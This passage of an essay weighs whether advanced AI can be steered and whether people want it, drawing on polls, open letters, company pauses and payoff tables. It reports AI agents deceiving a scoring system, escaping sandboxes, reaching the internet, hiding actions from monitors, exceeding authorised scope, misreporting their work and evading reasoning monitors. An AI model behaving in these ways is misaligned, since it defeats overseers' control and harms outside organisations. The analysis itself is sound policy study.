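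Cotra's forecast goes well beyond what the investigation established. The agents were clumsy in places, sometimes got in one another's way, and never found a general method of deceiving the scoring system during the period METR studied. They also made little effort to hide from people. Cotra does not find this reassuring, because she thinks they could easily have been much more secretive if they had been worried about human investigators. The transcripts can't show what they would have done in that case.

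### Evidence that steering works

Pope and Belrose made a general case for optimism in a 2023 essay, *AI is easy to control*, which put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1 per cent. They note that most children grow up to be reasonably kind, although parents can influence a child's brain only from the outside, with examples, rewards and punishments. Developers, by contrast, can examine every number in a neural network and calculate which changes would make a given behaviour more likely. They can also wipe a model's memory and repeat an experiment under exactly the same conditions, which psychologists cannot do with people.

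This is an advantage, and it made possible the sharp drop in covert actions in the OpenAI and Apollo study. Everyday experience supports the optimists too. Belrose and Pope point out that deep learning would have little economic value if networks didn't usually generalise as people want. A commenter on their later essay noted that assistants can follow instructions in other languages even though they were trained to follow instructions with English examples.

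*Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* objects that being able to see the numbers is far from understanding them. Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, compares a language model with an aeroplane. If an aeroplane tends to pitch to the left at low air pressure, its designers can probably work out why fairly quickly. If a model answers "apple" instead of "banana", finding a satisfying explanation might take decades. Developers can often correct the answer without an explanation, but they may be unsure what else they have changed.

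Pope and Belrose also argue that training would tend to remove a secret plan to kill people, because the parts of the network that produce the plan could do something more useful. This is plausible if the plan doesn't help the system do well in training, but less so if it does, for example if the system works hard because it expects to get what it wants later. Byrnes adds that a person can harbour a secret desire for years while thinking about millions of other things, so learning doesn't always erase a wish that never leads to action.

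Byrnes mainly criticizes the essay for treating today's language models as a guide to all future AI. He expects the most powerful systems to work more like a brain and to keep learning as they operate. Such a system would change whenever it read something new, so the results of an experiment on yesterday's version might not apply to today's. For systems that developers train much like current language models, he finds many of the optimists' claims and some of the pessimists' plausible.

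Anthropic has since tested whether AI can help with steering. In an August 2026 study, it asked automated researchers (AI systems that carry out research themselves) to correct ten failures in model behaviour, and they mitigated all ten. If AI can do this work, steering research may be able to speed up along with capability research, which would remove one of the main reasons to expect steering research to fall behind.

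Ten successes are also a small sample. If the automated researchers' true success rate were only 74 per cent, they would still succeed ten times out of ten about 5 per cent of the time. Mitigating a failure means reducing it, which may not be enough if a single occurrence could be catastrophic. The study is most informative about failures that people have already found and can measure. A system that was better than its developers at concealing its aims would present them with failures that nobody had identified.

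The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety report Anthropic published with the model in September 2026, rates the risk from misalignment as low. This is one of the most capable models available, so the rating is evidence that greater capability hasn't so far made models unmanageable. Anthropic knows more about the model than any outsider, but it was judging its own product and has a strong commercial interest in a favourable result. The rating also covers only one model at one level of capability, so each successor will need a new assessment.

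### Steering more capable systems

Pope and Belrose expect each generation of controllable AI to help people control the next, and think this could continue indefinitely. If it works, nobody has to oversee a superintelligence unaided. But the process depends on each step being very reliable. If each step had a 99 per cent chance of passing on good behaviour, that behaviour would survive 20 steps about 82 per cent of the time. With a 95 per cent chance per step, the figure falls to about 36 per cent. These calculations assume that steps fail independently and nobody repairs a failure. If later systems or their developers could find and correct earlier mistakes, the odds would be much better.

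METR's investigation was a small trial of this kind of oversight. The transcripts were far too long for the three investigators to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators couldn't have finished in the time available without them. But the agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One described an action without making clear that it was malicious and deceptive. The investigators didn't catch the model lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had lied.

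It is an open question whether more capable AI overseers would be better at supervising other AI systems. They would make fewer unintentional mistakes, but their work would also be harder for people to check. An overseer that shared the faults of the system it supervised could make developers more confident in that system without making it any safer.

Even a complete technical solution would only help if people used it. Byrnes would be pessimistic even if steering were easy, because he thinks some people will deliberately build systems that single-mindedly pursue a goal. They may want to win a war, make money or impress other researchers, or they may trust a safeguard that doesn't work. If a hundred groups each had an independent 1 per cent chance of building a dangerous system, the chance that at least one would do so is about 63 per cent. Whether that led to catastrophe would depend on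 how well everyone else, including developers who had steered their own systems successfully, could defend themselves, which Byrnes considers very uncertain.

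## Who wants highly capable AI and who holds it back

Byrnes worries that one group may be enough to build a dangerous system, even if every other developer can steer its own. According to the argument from lack of desire, too few people want highly capable AI for anyone to try to build it. Testing that claim requires deciding whose wishes count, because the public, users, developers, investors and governments want different things, and only some of them can start or stop a project.

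### What the public wants

In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing "too fast", 27 per cent said "about right" and 8 per cent said "too slow", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

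Someone who thinks a technology is moving too fast may still want it. A September survey by CBS News and YouGov suggests that most Americans feel this way about AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that very few of the 2,051 adults surveyed wanted to stop AI completely. Most wanted to slow it down, but most also thought that the United States must develop AI faster than China, and these goals conflict unless China slows down too.

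The wording of a question can push people towards caution. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) reports that in the 2025 Axios Harris 100 Poll, 77 per cent said businesses should get AI right even if this made progress slower, while 23 per cent preferred rapid progress despite possible errors. The second option mentions errors, which few people will defend. The Associated Press and NORC asked a more neutral question, and a clear majority still thought the pace was too fast.

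People's views also depend on whether the question is about AI in general or about superintelligence. A commenter on a post by plex (2025), *Statement on Superintelligence*, quoted a poll in which 64 per cent said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proved safe, and only 5 per cent supported fast, unregulated development. In a 2023 YouGov survey for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, 63 per cent wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence. Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?* gives the sample as 1,118 Americans. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the 2025 question allowed for development once safety was proved, while the 2023 question was about preventing it outright.

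People can also use a technology they dislike. In an October 2026 poll by ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos, 57 per cent of Americans said that AI was bad for society, but 50 per cent said that it was good for them personally, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. So at least 7 per cent hold both views, and the true share could be much larger. A student may think that schools would be better off without AI and still pay for a program that helps with her essays, which helps to fund the next program.

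These polls give some support to the claim that superintelligence is unwanted, at least on present terms. But all the respondents were American, and a poll doesn't show how much people would give up to get what they want.

### What scientists and developers have signed

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, released a one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence. The institute reported that almost 65,000 people had signed it by the end of the month, including eight Nobel laureates and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The political signatories ranged from Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, to Susan Rice, who worked for Barack Obama.

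Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* describes a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists widely agree that people can develop it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports it. Only the second condition concerns whether people want superintelligence, so a signatory could want it very much but doubt that anyone can control it yet.

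In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies made a more limited request. Their open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. They wanted a way to slow down if it ever becomes necessary, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter as companies.

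By September, company leaders were asking for an actual slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks has time to keep up. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, went further, writing in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* that it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control.

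One reason to doubt such statements is that the companies might profit from the rules they request. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, quotes the Trump adviser David Sacks, who calls Amodei's proposals "regulatory capture" because large companies can absorb the fixed costs and small ones can't. He may be right about the effect of some rules. But Amodei has proposed applying his rules only to frontier developers, and the motive Sacks describes doesn't explain the unease inside the companies. Ya Libnan reports that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe their most powerful internal models can't be released safely, and that some want to stop training new ones.

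### Money, use and government policy

Investors' spending shows that they want highly capable AI. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, which UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) calls the largest such offering in history. OpenAI was meanwhile raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Lack of interest was a reasonable explanation when Goertzel said in 2009 that his project lacked money and programmers, but it no longer is.

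People can buy shares in Anthropic without wanting superintelligence. An investor may expect revenue from programs that write code and answer customers' questions, and never think about anything more capable. But the company decides how to spend her money, and it also trains new frontier models. Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* reports that before the share sale, Anthropic repeatedly told investors it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests, so they had some warning that safety might come at the expense of growth.

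The developers are also among the heaviest users. Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic adds to its own systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Developers want a more capable model partly because it would help them build the next one. Their demand could stay strong even if ordinary customers were satisfied with existing models.

Governments could override all these wishes, but the US government has chosen not to. The Los Angeles Times reports that President Trump opposes slowing AI development because he fears China would gain an advantage. In September the leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there were no new laws and no real enforcement, according to Ya Libnan. By contrast, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has called for a global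 pact to keep AI under human control, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the idea.

The claim that too few people want highly capable AI is false if it refers to those who can pay for it or build it. It is closer to true of the general public, most of whom can do neither. Huamani and Chan (2026) point out in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the leading companies could in theory slow down whenever they liked, and name competition, profit and Trump's opposition as the obstacles. Continued building is therefore weak evidence that the companies are glad to be doing it.

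### How developers can build what they would rather not

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. Suppose two developers each decide whether to build a powerful system or hold back. The invented numbers below show how good each result is for the developer making the choice.

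| Your choice | The other developer holds back | The other developer builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 1 |
| Build | 4 | 2 |

If the other developer holds back, a developer gets 4 points for building and 3 for holding back. If the other developer builds, it gets 2 for building and 1 for holding back. Building is better by one point in either case, so both developers build, and neither has made a mistake or lied about what it wanted. Each gets 2 points, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get if both held back.

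The table leaves out the public's payoffs. Even if every bystander lost heavily whenever anyone built the system, the two developers would have the same payoffs and make the same choice. Developers can therefore build a technology that most people, including the developers themselves, would rather nobody built.

A small change in the numbers can alter the outcome. Suppose building alone gives only 2.5 instead of 4, perhaps because customers and staff leave a company that builds while the other holds back. Mutual restraint is then stable, because a developer that abandons it alone gets 2.5 instead of 3. Mutual building is also still stable, since holding back alone gives 1 rather than 2.

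Which of the two happens depends on how much the developers trust each other. If p is the probability that the other developer holds back, holding back is worth 3p + 1 × (1 − p) on average, and building is worth 2.5p + 2 × (1 − p). Holding back is better when p is above two-thirds. A developer who thinks its rival is as likely to build as to hold back will therefore build, even though it would prefer that neither did.

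Altman and Brockman describe roughly this problem when they complain that OpenAI makes safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow similar standards. Placing outside evaluators in each company could raise p by showing each company what its rivals are doing. A law could do more by penalizing anyone who built, whatever the others did. With a penalty worth 1.5, building would be worth 2.5 or 0.5 and holding back 3 or 1. Both developers would then hold back without having to trust each other, as long as they expected the government to enforce the law.

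Companies also make this choice repeatedly, so they can respond to one another. Suppose each developer holds back until the other builds, and builds from then on. Let d be the chance of another round. Holding back forever is worth 3 / (1 − d) in total, and building now is worth 4 + 2d / (1 − d). With the original numbers, then, holding back is worthwhile if d is at least one-half. This is encouraging for ordinary products, but less so for a system that could rapidly improve itself, because the first developer to build one might never have to play another round.

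Restraint gets harder as the number of developers grows. If ten developers each have an independent 10 per cent chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent. For that figure to fall below 10 per cent, each developer's chance would have to be about 1 per cent.

The developer who goes ahead is also likely to be the one who most underestimates the danger, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. If ten careful teams estimate the same risk, their errors may average out, but the team with the lowest estimate can go ahead alone and expose everyone to the danger.

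The assumption of independence matters a great deal. If one agreement bound all ten developers, and none would build while it lasted, a 10 per cent chance of its collapsing would mean at most a 10 per cent chance that anyone would build. This is why supporters of a pause usually want a joint one. An article from Fudan University describes a proposal for laboratories in several countries to stop at the same time, subject to verification. The reasoning is that a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind without making anyone much safer.

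### Technologies that people declined

People have sometimes declined valuable technologies, though the developers' dilemma can make restraint look hopeless. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* collects cases in which someone seemed to have a large incentive to pursue a technology and didn't. The research group uses the term "resisted technological temptations" only for cases where the deciding concern was something other than imminent harm to the decision-makers, such as ethics or the safety of distant strangers. A company that drops a product because it expects to be sued next month wouldn't qualify.

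One of its cases is geoengineering, which means deliberately altering the climate, for instance by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts estimates its value at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century, and dates the restraint from 1974 or 2006. On those figures, people have held back from a very valuable technology for at least twenty years.

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) argues that anyone who fears a machine that could destroy humanity should at least consider not building it. The usual alternative is to build a safe machine first. According to Matuschak's notes on the essay, her examples of valuable technologies that people have slowed for safety reasons include nuclear energy, genetic and reproductive technologies, medical research and recreational drugs. Grace also finds it odd that people ambitious enough to try to create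 something like a god give up so readily on coordinating a few companies.

These cases show that a large potential benefit doesn't guarantee that someone will pursue it. But they are weaker evidence about AI, because in several of them the benefit is hard for any one developer to collect. A country that cooled the planet would pay for the aircraft and be blamed for any drought, while everyone else enjoyed the lower temperatures for free, so geoengineering may never have offered anyone a 4 in the table above. The developer of a highly capable AI, by contrast, can charge for every use.

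Restraint has also often been partial. Many countries run nuclear power stations, and medical research goes on under strict rules. A better comparison for AI would be a technology that several rivals could have built for quick private profit but all left alone. But people tend to overlook technologies that nobody built, so there may be more such cases than the lists suggest.

*What if we just…didn't build AGI?* concludes from such cases that building AGI is a choice and not physically inevitable. That seems right, but it is a weak claim. The author admits that the historical comparisons are imperfect and doubts that a pause on all frontier AI is feasible.

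Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, in his book *Superintelligence*, holds roughly that unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. If the conjecture is true, a lack of desire can delay highly capable AI but not prevent it, since desires change and one successful attempt is enough.

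The conjecture has no deadline, so fifty years of restraint over geoengineering doesn't refute it. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 2 per cent chance each year that someone builds a forbidden technology. Restraint then has about a 36 per cent chance of lasting 50 years and less than a 2 per cent chance of lasting 200. But if the risk starts at 2 per cent and shrinks by a twentieth every year, because inspectors improve or people lose interest, restraint has about a 67 per cent chance of lasting forever. The conjecture therefore depends on the yearly risk not shrinking too quickly, which nobody can establish in advance.

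Bostrom also does not conclude that delay is pointless. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) traces the term "differential technological development" to a 2002 paper by Bostrom. It refers to the idea that people should slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. Even if every technology is eventually developed, people may be much safer if they have a way to steer a superintelligence before one is built.

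### Systems that companies held back

In 2026 developers began to hold back systems they had already built or were about to train. Axios reported in July that Altman said the Hugging Face attack had forced OpenAI to pause training. In August, Profile's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности* described a two-week pause in training powerful models, after which the largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI had also extended its monitoring, which it estimated required about 20 per cent as much computing as the models being monitored.

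A second pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents attack its defences, and the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape their restricted environments. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. Its frontier models now train without access to the live internet, practising instead on stored copies of web pages, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*.

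Outsiders can't easily tell whether 11 days was long enough. METR and Redwood Research had separately found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

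In late September, OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done, Bloomberg reports. OpenAI knew how to make the model, and many customers would presumably have paid for it, so neither the difficulty of building it nor a lack of demand explains the decision.

The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's safety report, which says the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra, released in September, on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The quoted passages don't compare it with GPT-6.1 Astra, so they don't show how far OpenAI had fixed the fault that led it to shelve that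 model. They do show that OpenAI was willing to release a more capable model even though its ability to steer the model had not clearly improved overall.

Anthropic at first moved in the opposite direction, dropping its pledge in February 2026 to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy it would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The two-developer example shows why a company might do this, because a developer that promises to hold back whatever its rival does gets a payoff of 1 if the rival builds.

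Nine months later, Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model anyway, by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that the company also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research on improving later ones. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei called the delay very substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, a six-week delay would use up nearly half of its lead.

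The delay is only partial. Smaller research projects continue and will make up some of the lost time, UA.News reports, and Anthropic had released two new frontier models earlier in November. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that Amodei presents the measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait almost worthless. He supposes that once models are building their own successors, they might need another six generations to reach a dangerous level. Six waits of 14 days would add 12 weeks, while the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require would add 12 to 18 months. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains more broadly that Anthropic is still racing towards superintelligence while trying to set an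 example of safety.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build it first, the benefits are great and it is possible to build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible. Anthropic's decision to stop would therefore depend on its own judgement of whether AI can be steered safely.

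How much a company loses by holding back is also uncertain. OpenAI says that its September pause came at "a real competitive cost", but it gives no figure. Freedom Bunker reports that Google, meanwhile, released four versions of its Gemini 4 model between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic's shares rose by about 8 per cent in early trading on the day its delay was announced, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. This suggests that a short delay may not drive investors away, though one day's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence.

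### Whether poor steering makes a system unwanted

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a company not wanting to release a capable system because it couldn't steer it well enough. A customer who asks an agent to tidy a database doesn't want it to explore the rest of the network. An agent that explores anyway is worth less to her, so its developer has a commercial reason to fix it.

The two-developer example can include this effect. Suppose building alone is worth 4 if the system stays under control and −1 if it escapes, and the developer puts the chance of escape at r. Building alone is then worth 4 − 5r on average. With the other payoffs unchanged, this is less than the value of mutual restraint once r is above 20 per cent, and at 30 per cent it is 2.5. Fear of losing control can therefore discourage a developer from building alone, as a penalty would.

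Fear of the damage AI could do restrains developers only if they share that fear and would suffer the damage themselves. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, so building remains attractive to him. Much of the harm from a badly steered system also falls on outsiders. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times. Those organisations had reason to wish the agents didn't exist, but they didn't decide whether to run them.

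Customers also can't object to a fault they don't know about. A system that behaves well only when it recognises a test will sell as well as one that always behaves well. Poor steering therefore reduces demand most when it is obvious, which is also when developers can most easily correct it.

Better steering would increase the demand for capable systems. OpenAI resumed training as soon as it was satisfied with its repairs, and the people who signed the Statement on Superintelligence would lift their prohibition if scientists agreed that development was safe and the public accepted it. People who object only on safety grounds don't want highly capable AI because a technical problem remains unsolved. Solving that problem could even make restraint less stable, because the value of building alone would rise back towards 4.

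Some objections to highly capable AI would remain even if it did what its owners intended. Altman and Brockman warn that a perfectly aligned system might still be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes Altman as writing that society will soon have to decide how much more intelligent than people it is comfortable letting AI become. Other people object to what the owners intend the AI to do. The Los Angeles Times quotes a truck driver in Minnesota whose main worry is that self-driving trucks will take his job, which they would do just as surely if they went exactly where their owners sent them.
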